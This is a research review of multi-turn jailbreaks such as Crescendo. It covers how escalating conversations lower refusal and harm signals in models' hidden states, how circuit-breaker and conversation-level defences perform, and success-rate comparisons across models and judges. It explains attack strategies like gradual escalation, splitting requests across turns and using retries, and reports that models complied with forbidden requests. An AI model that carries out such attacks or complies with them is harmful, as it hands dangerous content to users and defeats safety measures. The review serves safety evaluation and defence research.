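A multi-turn jailbreak uses a model's dependence on earlier turns to get forbidden content. The best-studied method is Crescendo. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes it as a conversation that begins with a harmless general question and escalates gradually, referring back to the model's own replies.

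When a multi-turn jailbreak succeeds, the model may not have represented its reply as harmful, or it may have done so and replied anyway. The reply can look the same in both cases. Researchers could distinguish them by examining the model's hidden states, but the result depends on which tokens they examine and whether their probes still work in the middle of a conversation.

### The same reply after different histories

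Bullwinkel and colleagues, a group at Microsoft, studied five successful Crescendo conversations in Llama-3-8B and in a version of it with an added defence called circuit breakers. They wanted to know how the history changes the hidden states of the forbidden reply. Different replies have different hidden states anyway, so they kept the final reply fixed and varied how many turns the model read:

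k = 1: the last user message and the final reply

k = 2: the turn before that, the last user message and the final reply

k = n: the whole conversation

They recorded hidden states only at the tokens of the final reply. The reply is the same in every version, so any difference in the hidden states must come from the text before it.

To interpret the states, they trained a probe for each model on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless exchanges, each with one request and one reply. The probe labels every token as harmful or harmless, and the score is the share of the final reply's tokens that it labels harmful. The probes labeled 99.7% and 99.9% of held-out tokens correctly. But the researchers seem to have split the data by token, so many of the test tokens probably came from replies that the probe had partly seen in training.

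In both models, the harmful share tended to fall as the conversation history grew. The sharpest drop usually came when the history grew from one turn to two, though one conversation was an exception. With the full history, the reply's hidden states were closer to those of the harmless training examples than to those of the harmful ones.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that Crescendo works because no single message contains explicit harm. On their account, the model's hidden states stay in a "benign" region at each turn, so it complies throughout and never has to switch from refusing to complying. By the last turn, the conversation history contains everything the model needs to write the forbidden reply.

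The sharp drop from one turn to two may have a simpler cause. Crescendo's messages refer back to earlier replies, so the last one can be incomplete without them, like "now put that in a table" without the text it refers to. With k = 1, the reply follows only that last message and has little context. Adding one earlier turn can supply what is missing, so that the reply follows naturally.

### Which parts of the history matter?

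The researchers next put the whole conversation into a single user message, which removed the markers showing that the assistant had written part of it. The harmful share hardly changed. When the model with circuit breakers answered these single messages, it still produced the forbidden content in four of the five cases.

The effect therefore doesn't require the model to have written the earlier replies, or even for them to be presented as its own. This agrees with the experiments on replayed conversations. The turns still help an attacker by getting the model to write text that the attacker would otherwise have to supply.

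Next, the researchers hid the model's earlier replies from the final one by blocking attention to them. In some conversations, this raised the harmful share, so the model's own replies had helped make the final reply look harmless. In others it made much less difference, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the user's messages mattered most there. If they blocked attention only from the final reply, some information from the hidden replies could still have reached it through later user messages.

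Finally, they replaced the history with a direct request for the forbidden content. The harmful share of the same final reply rose considerably in every case. However, this change both removes the conversation and adds an explicit statement of the harmful goal, and the probe may be responding mainly to that statement. Adding the direct request to the end of the full conversation would help separate the two effects.

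### Circuit breakers and the multi-turn gap

Most safety training teaches a model to refuse certain requests. Circuit breakers instead act on the hidden states that the model has while it produces harmful text. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, fine-tune a copy of the model and compare its hidden states with those of the original, which stays frozen. The training minimises one quantity on harmful texts and another on harmless ones:

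loss on harmful texts = max(0, cosine of the angle between h_original and h_copy)

loss on harmless texts = distance between h_original and h_copy

Suppose a harmful text gives the original model the state (3, 4). If the copy's state is (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96, and training pushes the copy's state away from the original's. If the copy's state reaches (4, −3), the two states are at right angles, the cosine is 0, and training stops pushing them apart. On a harmless text, any departure from the original model's state adds to the loss, so the copy should behave as before. The weight on harmless texts starts at zero and rises during training until both losses count equally.

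After this training, a model that begins a harmful reply should lose the internal states it needs to continue. When Bullwinkel and colleagues asked the defended Llama directly for forbidden content, it usually refused, and in one case it produced a long string of repetitive nonsense.

In the original single-turn tests, circuit breakers reduced the average success rate on Llama-3-8B from 38.1% to 3.8% across plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. Automated Crescendo attacks, however, succeeded in 54.2% of conversations with the defended model, compared with 64.2% for the undefended model. Circuit breakers thus reduced the success rate by about 90% in the single-turn tests and about 16% against Crescendo.

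The two sets of tests used different goals and judges, and each Crescendo conversation gave the attacker many chances, so 54.2% and 3.8% are not directly comparable. The comparison between the two models under Crescendo is fairer but noisy. On one of the ten goals, the success rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1%, while on another it rose from 52.9% to 62.5%. These rates are not multiples of 5%, as they should be with 20 conversations per goal, so some conversations seem to be missing from the published figures.

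The failure is somewhat surprising given the training data. For Llama-3, Zou and colleagues found it practical to keep only the replies from the harmful examples, without the harmful requests. The defence should therefore react to a harmful reply even when no harmful request comes before it. The Crescendo results suggest that a long, harmless-looking conversation changes the reply's hidden states enough to prevent that reaction.

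Circuit breakers can also fail against single prompts. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested them against PAIR, an attack that repeatedly rewrites a single prompt. Circuit breakers reduced PAIR's success rate from 47.0% to 11.7% on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 74.8% to 51.5% on Qwen-2.5-7B. Part of the apparent multi-turn gap could therefore be a general weakness against text unlike the training examples.

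Extending the defence to more kinds of text can make models treat harmless states as harmful. This happened with harmless states that lay close to harmful ones when models were trained without an explicit boundary between the two. *X-Boundary* (2025), a later method aimed at multi-turn jailbreaks, trains that boundary.

### Does the probe detect harm?

In the model with circuit breakers, a low harmful share may only mean that the defence did not engage. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their probes on examples from the same two sets used to train the defence, and that training had deliberately separated the model's internal states for the two sets. A probe could therefore tell them apart by detecting whether the defence had altered a state, without measuring any judgement about harm. But the harmful share also fell in the ordinary Llama, which has no such defence, so this can't be the whole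 explanation.

A more general problem is that the probe must label every text harmful or harmless, even text unlike anything in its training data. It may label Crescendo replies harmless only because they don't resemble its harmful examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how far the probe captures the model's own representation of harm.

Such errors occur even without a conversation. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that a harm probe on Gemma-3-4B was 99.6% accurate on familiar data but correctly identified only 29.5% and 34.2% of the harmful requests in two other collections. The same kind of error could make a Crescendo reply look benign. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, also found that probes trained on short inputs generalised poorly to long ones. New probe designs helped with length but did not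 fully solve the problem for multi-turn data.

The reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found in factuality probes raise the same doubt. To test this for Crescendo, researchers could put an unrelated harmless conversation of equal length before the same harmful reply. If the share the probe labels harmful fell just as far, the probe would be reacting to any earlier conversation, regardless of its content.

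Another approach is to train on conversations from the start, as Husieva and Alvarez (2026) did in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*. They used three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and three attack methods, including Crescendo. They computed a direction by subtracting the mean hidden state in harmless dialogues from the mean in attack conversations, both taken at the last token of the user's final message. They then tested how well this direction separated attacks from harmless dialogues on new goals.

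The separation improved from early turns to late ones, especially for Crescendo and one other method. It was generally best when the model read the full conversation. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that multi-turn attacks do not succeed by suppressing the model's representation of harm.

This result conflicts less with the measurements by Bullwinkel and colleagues than it may seem. Husieva and Alvarez examined the user's message, before the model had begun to reply, and used a direction fitted to conversations. Hidden states can drift away from the harmful examples of a single-turn probe and still become easier to tell apart from harmless dialogues. Better separation also doesn't prove that the model recognises harm. Husieva and Alvarez point out that later messages in an attack may state the harmful goal more openly. A direction could pick up that difference in wording.

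Researchers also compared the final messages of successful and failed attacks. The direction in the model's internal states that separated the two groups was only weakly aligned with the harmfulness direction and gave less consistent results. A monitor that detects harm in a conversation may therefore be unable to predict whether the model is about to comply.

Chua and colleagues studied single-prompt jailbreaks in Llama-3.1-8B by averaging the hidden states over the first 32 tokens of each reply. For PAIR and for an attack that assigns the model a persona, these averages were close to those for ordinary harmful replies, even though PAIR's prompts had not registered as harmful. Replies to an attack that disguises the request as code gave a weaker signal.

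Complying with a jailbreak therefore doesn't by itself make the model represent its reply as harmless. Crescendo replies may differ because of the preceding conversation or because the two research groups measured harm differently. Chua and colleagues fitted their direction to the model's own harmful and harmless replies, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues used a nonlinear probe and an existing dataset. Neither group applied its method to the other's material.

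The Crescendo measurements also come from only five conversations and from small models released in 2024. Newer models can be much harder to attack this way. In one controlled comparison, *MT-JailBench* (2026), Crescendo succeeded on 45.9% of goals with Llama-3-8B and 18.3% with GPT-5. GPT-5's hidden states are not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can check whether successful attacks on it produce the same internal patterns as in the small models.

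### The refusal direction over three turns

The refusal direction offers a different measurement because it concerns what the model is about to do. In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the position of Llama-3-8B's internal states along this direction (their projection) during jailbreak conversations the researchers designed. A higher value means more activity associated with refusal.

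| Input | Projection at the final layer |
|---|---|
| Direct harmful request | 2.35 |
| After turn 1 | 0.13 |
| After turn 2 | 0.08 |
| After turn 3 | −0.0081 |

About 94% of the total fall happens at the first turn. The later falls of 0.05 and 0.09 are so small by comparison that they may be noise. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe a steady movement away from refusal, with an abrupt shift at the start and smaller steps afterwards.

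They also used t-SNE to draw a two-dimensional map of the hidden states, in which the first step is long and carries the model from a refusal region to a compliance region. t-SNE tries to keep neighbouring points together but doesn't preserve distances reliably, so the length of that step is weak evidence for an abrupt change.

The first reading comes from the bare request, while the later ones come from conversations with different wording. The fall from 2.35 to 0.13 could therefore be due more to the new wording than to the added turn. *ALTSTEER* (2026) tested the effect of adding a turn without changing the request. A detector of refusal-related activity responded to 93.0% of harmful requests on their own, and to 89.5% when one harmless exchange on the same topic came first. So an earlier turn has little effect in itself, at least when there is only one.

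Li and colleagues' abrupt shift and Bullwinkel and colleagues' gradual account of Crescendo could both hold for a single conversation, because the two studies measure different things. Li and colleagues follow a conversation forward in time as each new message arrives. Bullwinkel and colleagues start from a finished conversation and add earlier turns in front of the same reply, so going from k = 1 to k = 2 adds the second-to-last turn.

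The accounts differ on the model's state at the start of the conversation. Li and colleagues describe a model that moves from refusal to compliance early and then stays there. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe one that complies from the start, because the first messages are harmless, and keeps complying because the later ones never become explicit enough to trigger a refusal. Either account could be right for a particular attack, since attacks begin in different ways.

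### Changing the history before a fixed request

Li and colleagues also tested directly whether the history affects compliance. They kept the final request the same and changed the earlier parts of the conversation. Compliance fell substantially when they shuffled those parts, and it also fell when they cut each part to a fraction of its length.

They conclude that compliance depends on the path through the conversation, not just its content. But shuffling a conversation also makes it less coherent, and the final request may no longer follow from what comes just before it. Shortening it removes information the model could use in its reply. The tests show that the history matters, but they don't establish why.

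Compliance was lower when the researchers kept the last two parts of the history than when they kept only the last one. If each part simply added to the push toward compliance, two should have worked better than one. Li and colleagues suggest that a middle part without its introduction acts as noise.

Inserting a refusal lowered compliance wherever it appeared, most strongly when it came late or replaced the opening part. Because the final request stayed the same, this is better evidence that refusal carries over from earlier turns than a run of refusals in ordinary dialogue, which similar requests alone can produce. The model may also take the inserted refusal as a sign that the topic is objectionable, as it might a warning from the user.

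In a separate test on Llama-3-8B, Li and colleagues removed the accumulated history, so the model received a series of isolated requests. The share of goals on which the attack succeeded fell by 25.5 percentage points, from 94.0% to 68.5%, the largest drop from removing any one component. The attack still succeeded on most goals without the history, although the researchers write that the failures fundamentally rely on accumulation across turns.

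Turning off retries lowered the success rate by 19.7 points. This removed the extra attempts and also left refusals in the history that the procedure would otherwise have kept out, so the drop reflects both changes.

### Does low refusal activity cause compliance?

Arditi and colleagues showed that low refusal activity can cause a model to comply when they suppressed the refusal direction. But this was an artificial change, and a conversation may lead to compliance in another way.

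If a model interprets a request as harmless, that interpretation explains both its low refusal activity and its compliance. Li and colleagues note that harmless technical discussions and creative writing also show low refusal activity, so they advise against using a threshold on the refusal direction alone to detect attacks. For the same reason, low refusal activity during a jailbreak doesn't show that the conversation has suppressed a refusal response.

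The paper's comparison with other attacks also weakens the case that the fall in refusal activity plays a causal role. Conversations from two earlier methods, X-Teaming and ActorAttack, kept substantially positive values on the refusal direction. Yet these methods succeeded on 85.5% and 79.0% of goals with the same Llama model, compared with 89.0% for the conversations in which refusal activity fell almost to zero. An attack can therefore succeed without a fall to zero, although a smaller fall might be enough.

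Recognising harm and refusing are distinct processes, so a jailbreak could interfere with either one. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, by Zhao and colleagues, reports that steering a model along a harmfulness direction makes it treat harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tends to make the model refuse without reversing its judgement of harm. Some jailbreaks reduce the refusal signal but leave that judgement in place.

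Chua and colleagues found both patterns among attacks that use a single prompt. The persona attack lowered refusal activity while the harmfulness signal remained. PAIR lowered the harmfulness signal while the refusal direction stayed active, and its prompts still succeeded. The attack that disguises requests as code lowered both.

In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions were most similar around layer 12 and separated in later layers. Li and colleagues saw the largest difference between their conversations and other attacks around the same layer of the closely related Llama-3-8B. If the two directions are also similar there in Llama-3-8B, that difference could mean that the model recognised less harm, rather than recognising the harm and failing to refuse.

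A single direction may also miss much of what determines a refusal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) examined jailbreaks in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply. A refusal direction predicted the model's decision with a score of 0.648, where 0.5 is guessing, and a harmfulness direction scored 0.640. A probe that used the whole hidden state scored about 0.12 higher than the best single direction. A projection near zero therefore does not necessarily mean that all refusal-related activity is gone.

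Changing the hidden states during a successful jailbreak would be a more direct test. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for single prompts. On a Llama model, replacing an average of six to eight hidden states in the early layers was enough to bring back a refusal. Earlier steering methods changed the states at every input token, and a prompt could have 50 to 200 tokens.

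None of the multi-turn jailbreak studies discussed here includes such an intervention, and restoring refusal would not by itself show that a weaker refusal direction had caused the model to comply. Arditi and colleagues made models refuse even harmless requests by adding this direction, so adding enough of it can produce a refusal whatever caused the compliance. The test would need to add no more than the drop seen in the jailbreak, and to add the same amount in harmless conversations on the same topic.

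## How much of a multi-turn jailbreak's success comes from the history?

In 2024, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks yet* reported that people who talked to defended models over several turns got forbidden content for more than 70% of the goals in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Automated single-message attacks had single-digit success rates against the same defences. Long conversations may weaken a model's safeguards, but the gap could also arise because the people were able to read each reply before writing the next message and try again after a refusal.

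Multi-turn jailbreaks could succeed for three reasons. The accumulated history may change how the model responds. The attacker may use the replies as feedback to find wording that would also have worked in a new conversation. The extra turns may also give the model more chances to make a mistake. All three can happen in the same conversation.

### How far do extra tries go?

If each independent try has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 41% over five tries (1 − 0.9⁵) and 65% over ten. A tester who compared one message with five would see the success rate roughly quadruple, even though neither history nor feedback had any effect.

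If a model complies on 10% of single tries, the success rate over five tries depends on how that 10% is spread across goals. If every goal has a 10% chance on each independent try, five tries succeed on about 41% of goals. If the model always complies with one goal in ten and never with the others, five tries still succeed on only 10%. Real models fall somewhere in between.

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of retries with scripted conversations, in which the user's messages are fixed in advance. Every try starts a new conversation, so extra tries don't lengthen the history. On Llama-3.1-8B, scripts from an older collection called SafeDialBench succeeded in 11.8% of cases with one try, 26.7% within five and 35.3% within ten, so retries alone tripled the success rate. If every script had the same chance of success on each independent try, the rates would have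 been 47% within five tries and 72% within ten. The actual rates were lower because some scripts hardly ever work.

Retries also give the judge more chances to be wrong. People checked a sample of the *MultiBreak* conversations and found that Llama Guard, the model that judged these replies, had wrongly flagged 2.4% of the harmless replies from Llama-3.1-8B. If such errors were independent, ten tries would produce at least one false alarm for 22% of scripts that never worked. For another target, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Llama Guard flagged 60% of the harmless replies in the sample.

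### Comparing attacks on equal budgets

*MT-JailBench* compared five automated attacks on GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama-3-70B and Llama-3-8B. Each attack first ran with its original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target. A second test limited every attack to ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts. The table shows each attack's published success rates, averaged over the four models. In the first two columns, each attack's own judge decides what counts as a success, while in the last column three judges must agree.

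| Attack | Large budget | Small budget | Small budget, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 88.7% | 68.4% | 32.7% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 85.9% | 81.5% | 19.2% |
| X-Teaming | 77.8% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| Crescendo | 57.9% | 58.8% | 48.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 53.0% | 23.8% | 16.7% |

Three of the attacks lost 20 to 29 points with the smaller budget, so much of their success came from searching longer. Crescendo lost no points, and it rose from fourth place to first when the judges also had to agree. Foot-In-The-Door depended heavily on its judge and barely on the budget.

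The smaller budget does not isolate the effect of the history, because ten exchanges still allow a long conversation, retries and feedback. Crescendo's remaining 48.8% could come from any of these three.

*MT-JailBench* also measured how the success rate changed with the number of complete runs. One version of the attack used the same general strategy in every run and relied on random sampling for variety, while the other used a different plan for each run. The first version's success rate was high within a few runs and the second's rose more gradually, but they ended at similar levels. Since every run started a new conversation, the gain from further runs could not have come from a longer history.

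### The same content in one message or several

Researchers can test the effect of the turns more directly by sending the same content in one message or several. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, did this with disguised harmful requests to eight models and labelled the replies by hand. The requests succeeded 21.0% of the time as single messages and 24.1% when split. The user's messages did not depend on the model's replies, so the three-point difference excludes any benefit from adapting to them.

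Gibbs and colleagues put more weight on their finding that different attacks worked in the two formats. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only when split across several turns, and 8.3% worked only as a single message. Those percentages are consistent with as few as twelve successful attacks, five in the first group and one in the second. Some mismatches would also occur if the researchers sent the same prompt twice in the same format, because a model's replies can vary between runs.

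*One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) started from 537 conversations in which people had jailbroken a model. It combined the user's messages from each conversation into one message, without the model's replies, and tested three layouts of that message on four models from 2024. The paper reports that the single messages beat the original conversations by up to 17.5 percentage points, but that figure uses the best of the three layouts for each conversation, so it compares three tries with one. Individual layouts did between 7.8 points worse and 14.3 points better than the conversations. Averaged over all layouts and models, the single messages succeeded 78.5% of the time and the conversations 76.8%.

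The conversations did better on a stricter measure, receiving the judge's highest score for harmfulness 25.2% of the time, compared with 20.3% for the single messages. The scoring may also have favoured the single messages, because the reply to a single message had to answer every question, whereas Ha and colleagues scored only the last reply of each conversation.

These results agree with the earlier test by Bullwinkel and colleagues, in which four of five Crescendo conversations still worked when the user's messages were combined into one. These jailbreaks often don't need separate turns or replies from the model. But the earlier content may matter, because the combined message contains everything the user wrote. The people who wrote those messages could also read the model's reply to each one before writing the next.

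*MultiBreak* includes a small test of whether longer conversations work better. Song and colleagues used their generator to turn 50 new harmful requests into scripted conversations. With one try each, averaged over three small models, the original requests succeeded 10.0% of the time, scripts of two to six turns 17.5%, and scripts of seven to ten turns 16.5%. The shorter scripts' advantage over the original requests could come from the persuasive rewriting as well as from the added turns. The longer scripts did no better than the shorter ones, which is some evidence against a steady build-up with length, although the generator was trained mainly on shorter scripts and its longer ones strayed further from the original request.

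The main comparison in *MultiBreak* shows a larger advantage for multi-turn scripts, and the advantage grows with the number of turns. However, it is weaker evidence about the effect of the history, because a different generator wrote the single-turn prompts and the multi-turn scripts were selected for having already succeeded against several models.

Single-message attacks can do better than multi-turn ones, depending on the target model. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared published attacks, allowing one attempt per HarmBench goal and limiting most of the multi-turn methods to five turns. On Qwen2.5-7B, the single-message attack AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 71.1% of goals and the multi-turn attack Crescendo on 64.2%. On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 3.8% and the multi-turn attack ActorAttack (an earlier name for ActorBreaker)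 on 40.9%. One attempt can involve many messages to the target, so these comparisons don't fully equalise the attacks' budgets.

### How much of a successful conversation is needed?

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, took finished attacks and removed user messages from the beginning. They ran the remaining messages, unchanged, in a new conversation, and the model wrote new replies. They define the effective horizon as the smallest number of final messages that recovers the original score:

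effective horizon = smallest k for which (score with the last k messages) ≥ (original score) − ε

Here ε is the drop in score that the researchers allow. They divide the effective horizon by the number of messages in the original attack. If a five-message attack still works with only the last two messages, its effective horizon is 2 and its ratio is 0.4.

In successful two-turn attacks, the share of messages needed to repeat the success averaged 0.73 with X-Teaming and 0.68 with TROJail, another automated attack. With two turns, this share can only be 0.5 or 1, so the last message was enough by itself in about 54% of cases with X-Teaming and 64% with TROJail. In 111 successful five-turn X-Teaming attacks on Llama-3.3-70B, the average share was 0.51.

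Part of the fall from 0.73 to 0.51 comes from the measure, because the lowest possible ratio is 0.5 for two messages but 0.2 for five. The average effective horizon for X-Teaming still rose from about 1.5 messages to about 2.6, so longer attacks did need more messages.

Chance is a further problem. Testing several lengths gives each attack several opportunities to succeed again, and Wei and colleagues note that repeated replays could give more robust estimates. Suppose every replay of a five-turn attack has a 20% chance of success, whether it contains one message or all five. The earlier messages then make no difference at all. The chance that the first success comes at length k is

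0.8ᵏ⁻¹ × 0.2

In this example, a third of the attacks would fail at every length and so have no effective horizon. The average horizon of the rest would be 2.56 messages, which gives a ratio of 0.51, the same as the measured value. Chance can also hide a real effect of the history. If the last message alone happens to succeed once, the horizon is 1, even if the full conversation works far more reliably. Success rates over many replays at each length would distinguish these cases.

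The experiment shows that many successful attacks contain messages that aren't needed to repeat them. But the attacker may have needed those messages originally, because the replies to them may have led to the wording that worked. A replay with two or more messages also still has a history, though a shorter one made up of new replies. And since the ratio covers only attacks that had succeeded, it doesn't measure how often a final message alone would work on goals in general.

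He et al. instead deleted one earlier turn at a time, kept the attacker's final message, and had the model write its last reply again. In successful attacks, the new reply was harmless for 47.1% of the deleted turns. In failed attacks, deleting a turn led to a harmful reply in 5.9% of cases.

He and colleagues call the first group of turns critical to the attack, but some of them may only look critical because the model wrote a new reply. If the model would have given a harmless reply 30% of the time with the whole history in place, about 30% of turns would look critical even if none of them mattered. Two turns that supply the same information can also both look redundant, because deleting either one alone changes nothing, even though the attack needs one of them.

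The history contributes to a substantial share of successes, but most of the evidence does not show that it is essential. By Wei and colleagues' measure, the first message was necessary in 36% to 46% of two-turn successes. In the earlier ablation by Li and colleagues, removing the accumulated history eliminated about a quarter of the attack's successes. These figures come from specific attacks on open Llama models, so they may not apply to newer systems.

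The history can also make an attack less likely to succeed. Wei and colleagues found this when failed attempts stayed in the context. Their result fits with findings that models tend to keep refusing in ordinary conversations once they have refused, and that they comply less when researchers insert a refusal into the history. The effect seems to vary in strength between models. In a study by He and colleagues, attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could recover after a refusal in the first two turns, while attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely did. An early refusal may also be a sign that the model would have refused the goal anyway.

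### What does the attacker gain from feedback?

*MT-JailBench* replaced the components of Crescendo one at a time with those of other attacks to find out which mattered most. Changing the component that writes the messages had the largest effect. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks when budgets and judges were equal, use the previous reply to write each message. The other three plan their messages in advance. This suggests that feedback helps, but the attacks also differ in the instructions they give the model that writes the messages.

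Fixed scripts can still be very effective. With one attempt per goal and Llama Guard as the judge, the *MultiBreak* scripts succeeded 71.0% of the time on GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 49.9% for X-Teaming. Song and colleagues had trained the script generator on scripts that worked against other models, so feedback from one model can help against another without any adaptation during the conversation. The comparison probably favours the scripts, since Llama Guard also helped select them.

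A jailbreak's success can depend heavily on what the attacker's messages say, even when the number of turns and attempts is fixed. He et al. had a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, attack three open models with a limit of five turns and one attempt per goal. Training the attacker raised its success rate from 29.0% to 85.0% with the same targets and limits. It may have learned better wording, better use of replies, or how to build a more effective history, but the success rate does not distinguish between these.

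### How often do multi-turn jailbreaks succeed now?

Wei and colleagues provide the most recent comparison with a stated budget. They ran two attacks on 159 HarmBench goals, with one conversation of up to five turns per goal. If an attack had not succeeded by then, it continued for up to five more turns in the same conversation. GPT-4o rated the replies on a five-point scale, and only the highest score counted as a success.

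| Model | X-Teaming, 5 turns | X-Teaming, 10 turns | ActorBreaker, 5 turns | ActorBreaker, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5% | 90.6% | 32.7% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.9% | 81.1% | 37.1% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 54.7% | 26.4% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9% | 34.0% | 11.3% | 15.7% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 15.1% | 18.2% | 13.2% | 23.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 22.0% | 8.2% | 15.1% |

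Success rates differ more between models than between five and ten turns. The three explanations also predict different results for the extra turns. If each turn were an independent chance to succeed and all goals were equally hard, an attack should succeed on the same share of the remaining goals in the second five turns as it did of all goals in the first five. ActorBreaker comes close to this on five of the six models. On Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, it succeeded on 26% of goals in the first five turns and 27% of the remaining goals in the next five.

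With X-Teaming, the share fell on every model, from 47% to 15% on Gemini 3.8 Flash. The remaining goals are probably harder, and failed attempts in the history may also have made success less likely. If a longer history steadily weakened the model's resistance, the share should rise, but neither attack shows this. Such an effect could still exist if the harder remaining goals cancelled it out.

Measured success rates for a single model can differ widely between judges. Song and colleagues ran CoSafe, an older collection of scripted conversations, on GPT-5 with one try each. Llama Guard counted 0.6% of the attempts as successful and GPT-4o-mini counted 51.9%. On scripts from the *MultiBreak* method, the two judges gave 32.4% and 54.9%, respectively. Both were rating GPT-5's replies to the same messages, so any conclusion about its safety depends on which judge is used.

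The same caution applies to single-turn and multi-turn rates reported by companies. Cisco, which sells network and security products, reports that the success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 2.19% with a single turn to 11.16% with several, and the rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% to 24.68%. About five independent single-turn attempts would produce the same increase for Claude Opus 4.5, and about ten would for GPT-5.4. The gap may therefore reflect an effect of the conversation or only the extra attempts.

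OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, even over longer interactions. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks aimed at cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These refusal rates are not directly comparable with the share of goals on which an attack eventually succeeds, because an attacker can try more than once. If every request had an 8.5% chance of getting past Astra and each try were independent, at least one of five tries would succeed 36% of the time.

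A model's handling of single messages and its handling of conversations don't always improve together. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn testing but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 5 behaved similarly to Opus 4.8 in multi-turn tests, although Opus 5's replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable. Safety instructions in the system prompt improved how harmful requests were handled in both single-turn and multi-turn tests.

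## Can a defence detect where a conversation is heading?

Many safety filters check each message separately, so they can miss a multi-turn jailbreak that spreads its goal over several messages. A detector that checks the whole conversation might catch it. Such detectors also test the research on hidden states in practice. If the path of a conversation contains usable information about where it is heading, a detector should be able to stop attacks without stopping ordinary conversations.

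### Scoring messages and scoring conversations

Suppose a detector gives every user message a risk score between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm at 0.8. A path-based version keeps a running score and raises an alarm when that reaches 0.8:

running score = score of the new message + 0.5 × previous running score

The table shows two invented conversations, an attack that gradually escalates and a harmless course on computer security.

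| Turn | Attack: message | Attack: running | Course: message | Course: running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.84 |

No single message reaches 0.8 in either conversation. The attack's running score passes 0.8 at turn 4, so only the path-based detector catches it. But that detector also flags the security course, even though the messages there never become riskier. Under this rule, the running score approaches twice the message score, so any conversation whose message scores stay above 0.4 will eventually set off the alarm. A detection rate is therefore of little use without the false-alarm rate on harmless conversations of similar length and subject.

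### A barrier function for conversations

Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, use barrier functions from control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines within set limits. A barrier function marks off the states from which a system can stay safe. A car speeding towards a wall, for example, is already in an unsafe state if braking can't stop it in time. In a conversation, the safe states are those in which no plausible next message would draw out a harmful reply.

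Their filter uses a small embedding model to turn each user message into a vector u. A neural network f then updates a summary of the conversation, the state x:

x_k = f(x_{k−1}, u_k), starting from x₀ = 0

This state is separate from the chat model's hidden state. The researchers trained it to help predict the embedding of the model's reply, and once trained it depends only on the user's messages. The filter therefore works with closed models, but it tests for a warning in the path of the text rather than in the path of the chat model's hidden states.

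Another network predicts how a judge would rate the next reply on a scale from 1 to 5, where only 5 counts as unsafe. The risk score is

h = P(rating 5) − the largest of P(rating 1), …, P(rating 4)

If the network gives a rating of 5 a probability of 0.40 and its most likely safe rating a probability of 0.35, then h is 0.05. The barrier function takes the worst case over all plausible next messages and adds a safety margin η:

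φ(x) = max over u of h(x, u) + η

A state is safe if φ(x) is below 0. Hu and colleagues prove that a conversation stays safe if, at every turn, the current state and every state the next message could lead to are safe. The proof assumes that the network's predictions are correct. Since nobody can check every possible message, the filter used in practice calculates h only for the message the user has sent, and blocks that message if h + η is 0 or more.

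In one of the paper's examples, a conversation moves from heist films to a plan for a robbery. The values of h over six turns are −0.557, −0.623, −0.001, −0.001, −0.217 and 0.0002. The filter stops the last message, just before the harmful reply. However, the score doesn't climb steadily, and two innocuous questions about films came almost as close to the threshold as the last message did.

The next table shows attack success rates without and with the filter, and the share of harmless but alarming-looking prompts that went unanswered.

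| Model | ActorAttack | Crescendo | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.0% → 3.5% | 56.5% → 26.0% | 0.4% → 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.0% → 11.0% | 37.0% → 30.0% | 3.5% → 7.4% |
| GPT-5 | 35.5% → 4.0% | 35.0% → 15.0% | 5.2% → 12.2% |

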